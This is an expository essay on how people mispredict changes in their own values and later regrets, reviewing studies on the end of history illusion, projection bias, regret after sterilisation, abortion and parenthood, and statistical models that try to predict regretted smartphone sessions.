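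Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. People think well of their own values and like to believe they know themselves, so they may be reluctant to imagine changing. Or they may find change hard to imagine and conclude it is unlikely. People also seem to overestimate how stable others are, so self-flattery is probably not the whole explanation. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* surveyed 887 American adults about people in general. They judged personality to be more stable than almost anything else about a person, according to the news site Silicon Canals, and the researchers checked this belief against panel data on 166,971 people.

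### Memory, best guesses and noise

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that studies of the end of history illusion relied on people's memories of how they had changed instead of data on actual change. If 28-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 18, they will report more change than 18-year-olds predict, even when those predictions are perfect.

Quoidbach and colleagues tried to meet this objection for personality. They used Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a panel study that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 means no change. In the French sample, agreement was 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted personalities. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. However,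 the two samples came from different countries and took different tests, and there was no such check for values.

A separate objection is that someone can expect to change and still give "no change" as their best guess. Suppose a man rates self-direction at 5 and thinks that in ten years it is equally likely to be 3 or 7. His best single guess is 5, so the researchers record a predicted change of zero. Ten years later he will remember a change of 2, whichever way it went, even though he predicted as well as anyone could. The science writer David Berreby reports a version of this argument by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. If the man thinks each of his five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing, "the same" is the right answer to all five questions, although he expects two of them to change.

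The study of tastes provides weak evidence that this matters. People answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt, and the researchers then reduced the answers to "same" or "different". On the full scale the coefficient was only 0.06, about a third of the one used for the table.

A follow-up with 1,163 people avoids the problem because participants reported only how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change. They still expected less change than older people remembered. But this result also depends on memory, so no single study from 2013 rules out both objections.

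*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) surveyed 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 others shortly before and four months after they finished college. Each time, the students rated their personality and Schwartz's ten values. In the first survey they also predicted their later answers, and in the second they tried to recall their earlier ones. On average across the measures, the students underestimated future change by 0.72 standard deviations and past change by 0.51.

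Two answers given months apart differ partly through noise, whereas a person who rates the present and the future in one sitting can easily keep the two ratings consistent. Noise therefore inflates measured change over time more than predicted or remembered change. Molouki and colleagues used a five-question and a ten-question personality test. When other people took these tests twice within two weeks, their scores correlated at 0.80 on the short test and 0.92 on the longer one. The longer, more reliable test was the only measure that did not show the general pattern of underestimation. This is one exception among several measures, but it is what one would expect if noise produced part of the effect.

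Noise also complicates a dispute about life satisfaction, which is not a value but has a longer research record. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three MIDUS surveys, about nine years apart, in which 2,390 Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10. In the second survey, they also predicted their rating ten years ahead. About 36 per cent expected too little change, 26 per cent too much, and 38 per cent the right amount. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people did not have the illusion.

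Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that average life satisfaction can stay nearly the same while individuals' satisfaction changes, just as the average height of the lifts in a skyscraper hardly changes while every lift is moving. They found that individuals' ratings changed by more, on average, than the individuals had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, repeated this analysis on their own sample and agreed about the averages, finding 0.97 points of actual change and 0.82 of predicted change. However, the average predicted change can be too small even when most individuals did not predict too little.

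A little noise could produce the 0.15-point gap between those averages. If a woman's satisfaction is always 8, but she answers 7 one time in ten and 9 one time in ten, two of her answers will differ by 0.36 points on average. Her correct prediction of no change would then look like an underestimate.

### Expecting to improve

Busseri and Harris thought the direction of change mattered more. On average, people in their thirties, forties and fifties expected their satisfaction to rise by more than it did, while those over 70 expected it to fall by more than it did. These errors are harder to explain as random noise, which pushes answers up as often as down and so cancels out in the average. They are also harder to explain as best guesses, which should be too high about as often as too low.

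Molouki and colleagues found the same optimism about character. In their year-long study, 77 students' scores on the short personality test rose by an average of 13.1 points out of 100, and these students had predicted a rise of 7.7. The other 78 students' scores fell by an average of 12.3 points, and they had predicted a rise of 3.6. On average, all the students together expected to improve by about 5.7 points and improved by 0.3. They also expected their values to become more important overall, but the real rises and falls roughly cancelled out. A separate group of raters regarded an increase in any of the ten values except conformity as an improvement. The students therefore expected to change for the better and mostly failed to consider that they might get worse.

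*Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2021) reports four studies in which 934 people at British universities and among the British public rated how important various values had been to them, were now and would be in the future. Students in three of the studies said that self-transcendence, self-enhancement and openness to change had become more important to them and would become more so, while their ratings of conservation stayed roughly level.

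The students apparently expected to care more about both wealth and equality, which lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values. People over 35 in the fourth study came closer to recognising a trade-off, since they expected their self-enhancement values to fall and their self-transcendence values to mostly rise.

Young people may also be wrong about the direction in which their values will change. Foad and colleagues' participants aged 18 to 25 expected self-enhancement to become more important relative to their other values, and conservation less so. Smallenbroek and colleagues found the reverse among Germans up to the age of about 40. The comparison is loose, because Foad and colleagues did not follow anyone over time and the two countries may differ. If it holds, a forecaster would predict a 20-year-old student's future values better by assuming that she will change as earlier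 generations did than by asking her.

How people are asked about their values can also affect their answers. In one of the studies, some students rated only their present values, while others rated their past, present and future values side by side. On a scale from −1 to 7, students who rated all three periods gave openness to change an average present importance of 5.0, compared with 4.0 in the other group. Thinking about change was enough to make novelty and adventure seem more important.

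People are also optimistic about other people's values, and expect others to come round to their own views. Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton call this the *belief in a favourable future*. In six studies published in 2017, they found it for political views, scientific beliefs and tastes in entertainment and products. Donald Trump's supporters, for example, tended to expect that more people would support him in future, and his opponents that more would oppose him. At least one side must be wrong. The belief was strongest among people who regarded their view as objective fact. People who are confident that society is moving towards their views may not consider how they would change if society, including their friends and colleagues, moved the other way.

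### Projection bias

People who shop for food when they are hungry tend to buy too much. They know they will be less hungry after lunch, but they don't allow for how much less the food will appeal to them. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a general tendency to exaggerate how closely future tastes will resemble present ones. Bushong (2025) explains in *Projection Bias*, a lecture on their work, that people understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much.

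Their formula treats a prediction as a compromise between the two states:

predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

The number a measures the bias. At a = 0 people predict perfectly, and at a = 1 they assume they will always feel as they do now. Suppose a second pie is worth 10 to a hungry shopper now and will be worth 2 when she eats it. With a = 0.5, she predicts it will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. If the pie costs the equivalent of 5, she buys it and later finds she has paid 5 for something worth 2.

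Loewenstein and colleagues also apply the idea to habits. Someone who grows used to a comfortable life has to spend more to feel equally well off, but does not fully foresee this. She therefore spends too much early in life, and as time passes she spends more and saves less than she had planned.

Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang tested for projection bias in 2007 using records of catalogue orders for cold-weather items. A winter coat's usefulness depends on the months ahead, so the temperature on the day of the order should barely affect whether the buyer keeps it. But if cold weather makes people overvalue coats, those who order on very cold days should return them more often. The researchers estimated that buyers were about 4 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature had been 30°F (about 17°C) lower when they ordered it. This effect is small: if buyers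 normally return 15 per cent of items, for instance, it would raise the figure to 15.6 per cent. But the evidence comes from real purchases and doesn't rely on people's memories.

Projection bias cannot explain all the errors described so far. As long as a lies between 0 and 1, the prediction falls between the present and future levels. A student whose score will drop by 12 points should therefore predict a smaller drop, or none, but the students in Molouki and colleagues' study predicted a rise. The formula also cannot explain why young adults would expect self-enhancement to become more important to them if it will in fact become less important. Optimism about oneself seems to be a separate error, and a method that corrected only for projection would not remove it.

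The formula is also harder to apply to changes in values than to changes in hunger. Consider a man of 25 who is deciding whether to take a job abroad. Living near his parents is worth 2 to him now and will be worth 10 when he is 45. With a = 0.5 he predicts 6, and if the job is worth 7 to him at either age, he takes it. With a perfect forecast, he would know that at 45 he will wish he had stayed. The hungry shopper should obviously choose according to how hungry she will be when she eats the pie. It is less clear that the man should choose according to his values at 45, because he will also live through the twenty years before then, and at 25 he may see his future attachment to home as a loss of ambition. The formula also requires both utilities to be on one scale. A shopper who has often been both hungry and full can roughly compare the two, but the man has no experience of being 45 to compare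 with being 25.

### Learning from other people's reports

Predicting one's own future feelings is called *affective forecasting*, and people usually do it by imagining the event. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people predict better from someone else's report of the event. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Those who had only her report predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, on how people would feel after a peer had judged them, gave the same result. Yet most participants believed that information about the event itself would have helped them more.

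The method works because people react more similarly than they suppose, and because someone who has had the experience doesn't need to imagine it. It could therefore help people who face a transformative experience. A couple wondering what parenthood is like might learn more from a neighbour with twins than from trying to imagine it. They could also ask how her priorities have changed, since such changes are hard to imagine beforehand.

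But a speed date lasts five minutes and presumably leaves a woman's values as they were, so her report and the next woman's prediction are both about how enjoyable the date is by standards that neither expects to change. A parent's standards, however, may have changed since having a child. If she says she would never go back, that is evidence that the couple will later say the same, and so endorse the change retrospectively, but not that they endorse it now. Similarly, Bob could ask a dozen committed conspiracy theorists whether they were glad to have seen the material. He would have good reason to avoid it even if their answers were likely to predict his own later verdict very accurately.

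People can also misjudge what they will later value by asking only those who stayed with a choice. A young man considering a monastery will probably talk to monks. If half of all novices leave within five years, the monks' contentment is evidence only about the half whose values came to fit the life. Some of those who left could tell him that their values never changed as they had hoped, and others that their values changed and then changed back. He would learn even more from novices who had written down on arrival what they expected to value, because he could compare those expectations with what they came to value and would not have to rely on anyone's memory.

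## What regret measures and how often large decisions are regretted

Researchers have asked thousands of people whether they regret having children, being sterilised or ending a pregnancy. Their answers may help predict how others would come to see the same choices, but many of the reasons people regret a choice have nothing to do with a change in their values.

### Kinds of regret

A young lawyer might join a corporate firm for the money, planning to leave after three years and work for poor clients. If the firm collapses and she loses her savings, she will regret the outcome. If the job goes well but she accepted it over lunch without asking about the hours, she may still regret having decided carelessly. And if after ten years she is rich, cares more about status than clients, and dislikes this in herself, she regrets having become someone with different values.

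Of her regrets, only the one over what she has become bears directly on value change. Losing her savings would have upset her just as much on the day she joined the firm, so a forecaster could predict that regret from the firm's accounts without knowing how her values would develop. Her regret over being careless doesn't depend on value change either, since she could have recognised the carelessness the next morning.

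A change of values can also make someone regret a choice without regretting the change itself. Suppose a woman has her fallopian tubes tied at 28 because she wants no children, and by 38 she wants them very much. She regrets the operation, but she may be glad that she now cares about having a family. In that case, she endorses the change in her values and regrets only the choice her old values led to.

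In each of these cases, the person may blame herself and wish to undo the choice. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* treats both reactions as typical of regret, so we can't tell whether her values have changed just because she says "yes, I regret it."

### The Decision Regret Scale

The most widely used questionnaire on regret after medical decisions is the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut developed in 2003, according to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*. Patients rate how far they agree with five statements:

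- the decision was right,
- they regret the choice,
- they would choose the same again,
- the choice did them a lot of harm, and
- the decision was wise.

*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* scores each of a patient's five answers as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with higher numbers for more regret, and averages them to get the patient's overall score.

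Suppose a man has a prostate operation that saves his life but leaves him incontinent. He agrees that the decision was right and wise and that he would make it again, and he disagrees that he regrets it. These four answers score 25 each because he doesn't agree or disagree strongly. He also agrees that the choice did him a lot of harm, which scores 75. His overall score is the average, (4 × 25 + 75) / 5 = 35.

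There is no standard cut-off. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* notes that researchers commonly count any score above 0 as regret and any score above 25 as an important level of regret. By these cut-offs, the man has an important level of regret about a decision he says he doesn't regret. If he had also disagreed that the choice harmed him, he would have scored 25 and still counted as having some regret.

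The statement about harm mainly concerns the outcome, and the one about wisdom mainly concerns how the person decided. The other three are overall verdicts. None of the five mentions values, so the lawyer who dislikes what she has become and the lawyer who lost her savings could get the same score. Patients with poorer physical and mental health also tend to report more regret, though the correlations in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* were not strong.

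People's answers to the five statements also don't always correlate. Cronbach's alpha measures this, and is close to 1 when people who score high on one statement also score high on the others. A Chinese translation scored 0.83 when its translators tested it, but only 0.40 among the lung cancer patients in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*. Perhaps it is hard to give one overall judgement of a treatment that is a wise choice but terrible to go through.

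### Regretted actions and missed chances

When researchers ask about regret may also matter. In 1994, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed that people's recent regrets tend to be about things they did, while their regrets over a lifetime tend to be about things they failed to do. In one of their studies, they approached 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York. Each person thought of the action and the inaction they most regretted from the past week, and said which they regretted more. They also did this for their whole life, either before or after the question about the past week. Of the 32 people, 17 chose the action for the past week, but only 5 chose it for their whole life.

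Gilovich and Medvec offered several explanations. People do more to fix a regretted action, such as apologising or changing jobs, and where they can't fix it, they work harder to come to terms with it. A missed chance is harder to accept because people can imagine it turning out better than it would have. The fears that held them back also seem weaker over time. A man who never asked a colleague out because he dreaded embarrassment may wonder at 60 what he was so afraid of. His values may have changed so that he cares less about embarrassment, or he may have learned that rejection isn't so bad.

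Thirty-two people is a very small sample. Yeung and Feldman repeated four of Gilovich and Medvec's studies in 2022 and found the pattern in all but the one from Ithaca. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, then repeated the Ithaca study with 2,600 visitors to a psychology museum in Chicago. Visitors with a blue card wrote down an action and an inaction they regretted from the last few days, and those with a red card did the same for their life so far. They then hung the card on one of two pegs to show which they regretted more.

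Of those thinking about the last few days, 58 per cent chose the action, compared with 51 per cent of those thinking about their whole life. The difference is in the direction Gilovich and Medvec predicted and is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 7 percentage points, compared with 37 in Ithaca. The museum's visitors were split almost evenly about their lives as a whole, so the larger study doesn't support the popular claim that people mostly regret what they didn't do. Richardson and Gilovich call their result a partial replication.

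They suggest that a museum is a noisy place for an experiment, and that many visitors were probably children, who haven't had long to brood over missed chances. Noise can't be the main reason, because careless answers would pull both percentages towards 50. If there had been enough of them to hide a majority as large as Ithaca's, they would also have hidden the 58 per cent. Age is more plausible, but they offer it as speculation.

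A more basic problem with using this pattern to forecast regret is that neither study followed a single regret as it aged. Last week's worst action may be a rude email, while a lifetime's worst inaction may be not going to university. The results therefore don't show that someone who emigrates this year will regret it less in twenty years, or that someone who stays will regret it more. Expectations of regret also differ between people. In *At Least I Tried*, those who were more focused on possible gains generally expected story characters to feel less regret about acting.

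### Rates for three large decisions

Sterilisation, abortion and parenthood are hard or impossible to reverse, and researchers have studied regret over all three in large samples. The most often quoted figures for sterilisation come from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), which *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization* summarises. More recently, *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) analysed a national survey.

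The best evidence on regret after abortion is the Turnaway Study, which recruited women at 30 American clinics between 2008 and 2010. *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari and colleagues, 2020) reports how the women who had abortions felt afterwards. Piotrowski surveyed parents in Poland for *How many parents regret having children* (2021).

| Decision | People | When they answered | What counted as regret | Rate |
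|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation (CREST) | US women, not a representative sample | Over 14 years | Regretting the operation | 20.3% if aged 30 or younger at the operation, 5.9% if older |
| Sterilisation (Chiang and colleagues) | The 16% of 3,076 US women surveyed in 2022–23 who had had the operation | Once | "Definitely" or "probably" wanting to reverse it | 21.3% |
| Abortion (Rocca and colleagues) | 667 US women, aged 25 on average | Eleven times over five years | "No" or "don't know" when asked if the decision was right for them | About 5% each time |
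| Parenthood (Piotrowski) | 1,175 Polish parents aged 18 to 40 | Once, when their children were about 6 on average | Saying they would choose a life without children if they could go back | 13.6% |

The table's figures for sterilisation and abortion come from different questions, so the fourfold difference between them does not mean that women regret sterilisation four times as often. A woman who remarries may want to reverse a sterilisation that she still thinks was right in her first marriage, while another may think hers was a mistake but not want a reversal at 48. The figures also depend on how certain a woman has to be to be counted. Only 13.5 per cent of the women in the 2022–23 survey "definitely" wanted a reversal.

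In the surveys from 2006 to 2019, the odds of wanting a reversal were about twice as high for women sterilised at 30 or younger as for women sterilised later, even after Chiang and colleagues allowed for income, marriage, number of children and other differences. We would expect this if young adults' values change more than older people's, as the long German surveys suggest. But younger women also have more fertile years left in which to meet a new partner, and regret is more common among women who want children with a new partner. Neither study measured the women's values before and after the operation, so we can't tell from the age difference how much of the regret comes from changed values.

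Some of this regret comes from how the decision was made. In one study that Chiang and colleagues cite, 34 per cent of the people who had read the US government's consent form still thought sterilisation was reversible. Black and Hispanic women were more likely than white women to want a reversal, and in the United States doctors have sterilised Black, Latina and Indigenous women against their will. A woman whose doctor pressed her into the operation can wish it had never happened, but she has little reason to blame her own judgement. The survey is also missing answers about reversal for 18 per cent of the sterilised women in 2022–23 and for nearly half in 2011–13.

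Regret over abortion varied less with age than with how women had felt about the decision. Statistical models estimated that, after five years, 99.8 per cent of women who hadn't found the decision difficult thought it was right, compared with 97.9 per cent of those who had found it very difficult. Women who thought their community would look down on them were also less likely to think their decision was right. In the last two years of the study, neither age nor any other demographic characteristic was clearly related to whether women thought they had made the right decision.

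These model figures are higher than the share of women who actually said yes at each interview, which was 95 per cent. An earlier analysis, *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015), explains that its figure of over 99 per cent is the chance that a typical participant would say yes. If 95 women in a hundred always say yes and five always say no, the typical woman is certain to say yes, but only 95 per cent of the group do. The 95 per cent is therefore the better figure for judging how common regret is.

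Many more women had painful feelings about their abortion than thought they had made a mistake. Among women who had an abortion near the clinic's time limit, 41 per cent felt some regret one week later, according to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation. Measuring only feelings would have given a rate about eight times as high as the one in the table. After five years, the average strength of regret was low, at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

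*The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* objects that a yes-or-no question can't record degrees of satisfaction. It adds that the question's opening words, "Given your situation", may have directed women's attention to the time of the abortion. A woman who had no money at 22 and has since become a devout Catholic might answer that the abortion was right for her, given her situation, and still condemn it by the values she now holds. The question can therefore miss regret that comes from changed values, though the study doesn't show how often that happened.

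Regret among the Polish parents varied with their circumstances. The rate was 9.8 per cent for married parents, 18.2 per cent for those living with or seeing a partner they hadn't married, and 27.3 per cent for single parents. It was 21.4 per cent for parents in a bad financial situation and 12 to 14 per cent for the rest. The rate differed little by the parent's sex or age within the sample. Parents with regrets also had more symptoms of depression, but the survey took place only once, so regret may have caused these symptoms or resulted from them. A depressed parent's answer might change with their mood even if their values stay the same.

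Surveys in richer countries gave lower figures, but again the wording differed. Piotrowski reports that 7 per cent of American parents over 45 said they would have no children if they could start again. In Germany, 8 per cent of parents fully agreed that they would not want children if they could choose again, and another 11 per cent "rather" agreed. The Polish parents could answer only yes or no, so whether Germans regret parenthood less often than Poles depends on whether "rather" agreeing counts as a yes.

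### What distorts the rates

People who are unhappy with a choice may be less willing to keep talking about it. About 72 per cent of the women in the abortion study took part in its last two years. If 5 per cent of them thought the decision wrong, but 20 per cent of the missing women would have said the same, the true rate would be 0.72 × 5 + 0.28 × 20 = 9.2 per cent. That is nearly double the recorded rate but still a small minority. The evidence that unhappy women were more likely to drop out is mixed. In the three-year analysis by Rocca and colleagues, women who felt less relief and happiness at the start were more likely to drop out, but women who thought the decision wrong were not. In the five-year analysis, Rocca and colleagues found neither group more likely to drop out.

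The sample was also incomplete from the start, since only 37.5 per cent of eligible women agreed to take part. Women who were sure of their decision may have been more willing to join. But over a third of the participants felt some regret when they enrolled, so the study didn't attract only women without regrets.

A separate problem is that people adapt to what has happened to them and find reasons to think it was for the best. The Turnaway Study also followed women whom clinics had turned away because their pregnancies were too advanced. *The Turnaway Study's Overlooked Findings* (Snyder, 2024), an article for an anti-abortion group, quotes a paper from the study. One week after the refusal, 59 per cent of these women still wished they could have had the abortion and 6 per cent didn't know. By the first interview after the birth, these figures had fallen to 11 and 1 per cent. Secular Pro-Life,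 another anti-abortion group, quotes a book on the study as saying that 7 per cent still wished for the abortion at the child's first birthday and 4 per cent after five years.

This steep fall could have several causes. Some women may have come to value motherhood more. Others may have changed their beliefs, having found that they coped better than they had feared. The question also means something different once there is a child. A mother who says she wishes she had had the abortion seems to be wishing away a particular baby she loves, so she may not want to tell an interviewer this even if it is true. The same reluctance may lower reported rates of regret about parenthood everywhere. These percentages don't show whether a mother's gladness about her child justifies what happened, which is a question for moral philosophy.

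Even an honest and complete survey would record only how people feel about the life they got. They have to imagine the alternative, and they may imagine it as better or worse than it would have been. Suppose that 100 people are offered a job abroad, and that we could know how each would feel ten years later if they went and if they stayed.

| | Would regret staying | Would not regret staying |
|---|---|---|
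| **Would regret going** | 2 | 8 |
| **Would not regret going** | 4 | 86 |

If all 100 go, 10 will regret it, whereas if all 100 stay, only 6 will. A survey after all 100 had gone would find 90 per cent content with their choice, and the next person to get such an offer might take this as a strong reason to accept, even though fewer people would have regretted staying. Two of the 100 would regret either choice, perhaps because they badly want both the career and a life near their parents. Another 86 would be content either way, so regret can't help them choose, though they might still be much better off in one place than in the other.

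Knowing both rates would help, but it would not be enough to fill in the table. If 10 per cent of people would regret going and 6 per cent would regret staying, anywhere from 0 to 6 per cent would regret both. The share who would regret only one option, and for whom the decision therefore determines whether they have regrets, could be anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent. A forecaster advising one person would need to know which group that person is in.

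The Turnaway Study comes unusually close to showing both outcomes of a choice, because it compares women who had abortions, many of them just inside the time limit, with women who were turned away because they were just past it. After a week, 41 per cent of those who had abortions and 50 per cent of those turned away felt regret. After five years, about 5 per cent of the women who had an abortion did not say it was right, and 4 per cent of those who gave birth still wished they had had one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 91 per cent of women would have regretted neither outcome at that point.

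The women who gave birth after being turned away weren't quite like those who got abortions. Belluck's *Abortion Is Found to Have Little Effect on Women's Mental Health* reports that 70 of the 231 women turned away miscarried or had an abortion elsewhere, and those who had an abortion elsewhere may have been the ones who would have minded giving birth most. The women who gave birth also hadn't chosen that outcome, so later wishing they'd had an abortion is not regret in the strict sense.

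Similar verdicts didn't mean that the women were equally well off, either. ANSIRH's *turnaway study*, a summary by the research group that ran the study, reports that being refused an abortion had serious consequences for women's health and wellbeing. Diana Greene Foster, who led the research, said that about 5 per cent of the mothers still wished they hadn't had the baby and that the rest "adjust". The Christian Institute's *Only 5% of women regret being denied an abortion* used her figure as its headline, but Foster denied that it proves women are better off having the baby. Likewise, the fact that 95 per cent of the women who had abortions approve of them doesn't by itself show that those women are better off.

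## Predicting what a particular person will regret

Suppose that 10 per cent of people who take a job abroad come to regret it. A woman with such an offer wants to know whether she would be one of them, but the rate alone gives the same estimate for her as for everyone else. To do better, a forecaster has to find something about her or her situation, known before she decides, that distinguishes people who will regret going from those who won't.

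A *regret predictor* is a statistical model that attempts this. Researchers would build one in five steps:

1. Choose an event, such as accepting a job abroad.
2. Collect information about each person that is available before the event.
3. Ask each person some time afterwards whether they regret it.
4. Fit a model that links the earlier information to the later verdicts.
5. Test the model on cases it has not learned from, including later events in the same people's lives and events in the lives of new people.

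Steps 2 and 5 are easy to get wrong. A man who regrets emigrating may remember having had doubts from the start, whether or not he had them. If researchers treat this memory as a record made at the time, their model will look better than it is. It will also look too good if they test it only on people whose habits it has already learned.

Smartphone use is convenient for practising predicting regret, because people open apps dozens of times a day and can say within hours whether they regret doing so.

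### Regretted phone sessions

In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) followed 29 young Android users in South Korea for a week. After some sessions on one of four popular apps, a prompt showed users a timeline of what they had just done, and they marked any parts they regretted. They regretted all or part of 26.5 per cent of the 4,069 sessions they rated. They regretted scrolling through posts and videos more than messaging or searching. In interviews, users said they had compared the session with what they could have been doing instead, such as sleeping or studying.

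In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked 17 adults in the United States to say, before using an app, why they were opening it. Each evening, the participants looked back at screenshots of the day's sessions and rated their regret. They most regretted sessions begun with no specific goal, followed by those begun to browse social media, and least regretted sessions meant for getting things done. Within social media apps, they regretted recommended posts and comment threads most. A predictor could use the participants' intentions because they were stated before the app was used.

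In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before a social media session began, how much the person would regret it. For seven days, 21 people, mostly undergraduates, wore an $80 smartwatch while an app logged their phone use. After social media sessions, the app asked them to rate their regret from 1 to 7, which produced 1,445 ratings. Stable differences between people explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in regret. The rest was between sessions by the same person, so predicting regret required knowing what made a person regret some sessions more than others.

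Participants also reported after each session whether they had spent more or less time than they had intended. This gap was about twice as strongly related to regret as session length was (regression coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both into one model, the coefficient for the gap fell only slightly, to 0.72, while the one for length halved to 0.18. Someone may therefore regret twenty unintended minutes more than an hour they meant to spend.

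But participants reported the gap at the same time as their regret, so the regret may have influenced the report. A student annoyed with herself for scrolling will probably say she meant to stop sooner. Guo and colleagues recorded intentions in advance and found that regret was only slightly higher when people strayed from them. Average regret was 2.87 out of 7 when people opened an app to communicate and did nothing else, 3.02 when they also did other things, and 3.95 when they had meant to browse social media all along. The two findings are compatible, because the first study measured extra time and Guo and colleagues measured a change of activity. Still, the effect of the gap might shrink if people had to state before each session how long they meant to spend.

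Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a phone can't observe the gap before a session starts, and left it out of their predictor. The predictor used 16 inputs from the phone, such as the time of day and recent screen time, and 19 from the watch, such as heart rate and movement. It was meant to identify the 34 per cent of sessions that people regretted more than their own median session.

The researchers measured the model's success by *AUC* (short for "area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen regretted session a higher score than a randomly chosen other session, with a tie counting as half. If a model scores three regretted sessions at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two others at 0.5 and 0.2, the regretted session has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives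 1.

When the model was trained on 70 per cent of a person's sessions and tested on the rest, its average AUC was 0.732 with phone data alone and 0.740 with watch data added. This small difference was less than the variation in results from holding back different sessions, and the two averages cover slightly different groups because two of the 21 people had no watch data. The researchers counted the model as usable for a person if its AUC reached 0.70, a conventional threshold. Among the 19 people with watch data, the model was usable for five with phone data alone and for five with both sources. Adding the watch data moved one person above the threshold and another below it.

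For new people, the model was hardly better than guessing. When it was trained on everyone except the person being tested, the average AUC was 0.536 with phone data and 0.555 with both. Ahmed and colleagues write in their abstract that the phone data "generalize across participants", which seems too strong a claim for an AUC of 0.536.

Even 0.740 may overestimate how well the model would do in practice. The researchers split each person's sessions at random, so the model could be trained on Thursday's sessions and tested on Wednesday's. The combined model's three most informative inputs were the previous day's screen time, the previous day's step count and the day of the week. These are the same for every session in a day, and within a single week they nearly identify the date. If a student had a miserable Thursday and regretted nearly everything she did on her phone, the model could learn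 this from some of Thursday's sessions and apply it to the others, but that would not help it predict her regrets the following week. Training the model on the first five days and testing it on the last two would rule this out.

### How many alarms would be right

A model's AUC doesn't depend on how common regret is, but the value of its predictions does. Suppose 1,000 people each make a choice, and 10 per cent will regret it. A predictor flags 70 per cent of the choices people will regret (its *sensitivity*) and leaves unflagged 70 per cent of the choices they won't regret (its *specificity*).

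| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Will regret the choice** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Won't regret the choice** | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| **Total** | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 340 alarms, or about 21 per cent, are right. The predictor makes more mistakes about the people who won't regret their choice simply because there are nine times as many of them.

The alarms still carry some information. A person's chance of regret is 10 per cent before the prediction, 21 per cent after an alarm and 4.5 per cent if there is no alarm. But if a developer reported only the share of correct predictions, this predictor would look worse than one that never raised an alarm. It is correct for 700 people out of 1,000, whereas the other would be correct for 900 but help nobody.

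With the same sensitivity and specificity, 55 per cent of alarms would be right if people regretted 34 per cent of their choices, as in the phone study, but only 11 per cent would be right if they regretted 5 per cent. Most of the large decisions that researchers have surveyed have regret rates between about 5 and 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of people regretted a choice, the predictor would need a specificity of about 92 per cent at the same sensitivity for half its alarms to be right.

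The phone model falls well short of that. Its AUC of 0.74 would correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of about 67 or 68 per cent each, if its scores for regretted and other sessions followed bell curves of equal width.

### Decisions that people make once

The participants in the phone study rated an average of 69 sessions each, enough for the model to learn something about their habits. A person has a first child only once, so a predictor for that decision would have to learn entirely from other people's data, and the phone model did worst when it had to do that.

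A larger study might do better than one with 21 participants, and some facts are clearly related to regret over large decisions. In the Polish survey of parents, for example, single parents expressed regret far more often than married ones. But the survey recorded whether people were single when they answered, and some may have been married when their child was born. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know whether they will later be single, because that depends on how their marriage goes.

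Having to wait for people's verdicts also causes problems. If researchers want to know how people feel ten years after emigrating, a model built in 2026 has to learn from people who left by 2016, when rents, visa rules and the job market were different. They could use newer cases by asking after one year, but someone who is homesick after a year may be glad after ten. Even for phone use, researchers have to decide when to ask. Cho and colleagues withdrew their prompt after five minutes because they wanted immediate reactions, while Guo and colleagues waited until evening partly because they thought people needed time to reflect.

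Without repeated cases, the forecaster has to rely on similar people. Suppose a database contains 3,200 people who took jobs abroad ten years ago, and the forecaster looks for those who match the woman on six yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether she has children. If each characteristic halves the remaining group, 50 people will match on all six. If 10 of them regret going, the estimated rate of regret is 20 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Matching on a seventh characteristic would leave only 25 people and widen the margin.

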